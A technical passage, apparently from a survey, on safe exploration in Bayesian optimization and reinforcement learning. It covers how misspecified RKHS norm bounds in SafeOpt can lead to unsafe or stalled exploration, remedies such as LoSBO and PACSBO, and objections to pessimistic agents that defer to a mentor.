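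The intervals depend on B, a limit on how sharply the safety function can vary. Formally, B bounds the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a set of functions determined by the Gaussian process's assumptions about how similar settings are to each other. A function with a larger norm can change more over a short distance.

Suppose a robot's safety margin must stay above zero, and an exact measurement at pressure setting x = 0 gives a margin of 1. If we model the correlation between the margins at two settings as exp(−distance²/2), the estimate at x is exp(−x²/2), and the interval extends B√(1 − exp(−x²)) on either side of it. In the table, the settings are 0.1 apart and the true norm is 5.

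| Assumed B | Settings the robot considers safe | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.4 to 0.4 | may try an unsafe setting |
| 5 | −0.1 to 0.1 | explores safely |
| 20 | 0 only | never tries another setting |

With B = 2, the lower bound at x = 0.4 is 0.15, so the robot treats that setting as safe. But a function with a norm of 5 and a margin of 1 at x = 0 can have a margin of −0.96 there. SafeOpt is likely to try such a setting because the intervals are widest at the edge of the safe set. Pessimism about safety fails for the same reason that lower bounds from a wrong linear model fail, but here a single failure could be permanent.

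*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports safety violations in experiments where the limit on the norm was too low, and warns that too high a limit can leave the algorithm stuck. It also argues that engineers currently have no way to derive a valid limit from what they usually know about a machine. Fitting a function to the data doesn't solve this, because the fitted function can have a much smaller norm than the true one, and in the example its norm is only 1.

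*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) presents a remedy called LoSBO. It uses a limit on how fast the safety margin can change and a limit on the measurement noise to decide which settings are safe, and uses the Gaussian process only to choose among them. If the robot's margin changes by at most 5 per unit of pressure, and is measured without noise as 1, the pressure can safely change by up to 0.2 in either direction. An engineer is more likely to know this kind of limit, but it can still be wrong, for example if a box gives way suddenly at a certain pressure.

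Another remedy is to estimate the norm. *PACSBO* (2024) does this from the data while assuming that the true function belongs to the chosen RKHS. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability. Any such estimate still relies on an assumption about how the function behaves between measurements.

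Algorithms for constrained MDPs, in which the agent must earn reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit, have similar requirements. Plaut, Zhu and Russell describe two such algorithms, published in 2021 and 2024, that guarantee safety from the start. Both require periodic resets, observations of the safety cost, and a policy known to be safe with some margin. An agent with only one gripper cannot reset after breaking it, and the break may be the first safety cost it observes.

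### Objections to caution

Declining to act can also cause permanent losses. Suppose the old gripper is failing, and without the modification the robot's reward will fall permanently from 0.6 to 0.4 per round. The modification still has a 50% chance of raising the reward to 0.9 and otherwise reduces it to zero, for an expected reward of 0.45. Trying it is now better on average, but a pessimist would decline because 0.4 is better than the worst case of zero. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call a similar problem "Heaven or Hell" because an untried action could lead to permanently high or low reward.

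Defenders of caution can reply that a pessimist doesn't have to treat inaction as safe. Cohen and Hutter's agent applies the same worst-case test to waiting as to any other action, and asks its mentor if every option could be ruinous. Asking works only if the mentor can answer in time. A robot that finds a fire at night may have to act before anyone responds.

Another objection to pessimism is that a sufficiently broad model class includes, for every action, a model in which that action leads to disaster. All actions then have the same worst-case value, so a pessimistic agent has no reason to prefer one over another. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

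Their own agent limits the problem by ignoring the least probable models and by deferring when the pessimistic value is zero. Assuming that actual rewards never fall below some positive amount, they prove that a zero pessimistic value makes the agent defer only finitely often. But raising β for greater safety also adds more disaster models to the set, so the agent may need help more often, or avoid harmless actions without ever testing them.

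Finally, the baseline may itself be unsafe. A setting that has not failed in 1,000 uses could still have a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 uses is about 95%. A mentor may likewise have avoided disaster by luck, or may have experienced only conditions that no longer hold.

One reply is that an agent that stays close to its mentor adds little to the existing danger. Cohen and Hutter also note that a mentor may be trustworthy when acting but unable to recognize a dangerous plan that someone else proposes, so their agent asks the mentor to act, not to approve its plans. This requires less judgment from the mentor, but it doesn't protect against a danger in the mentor's own routine.
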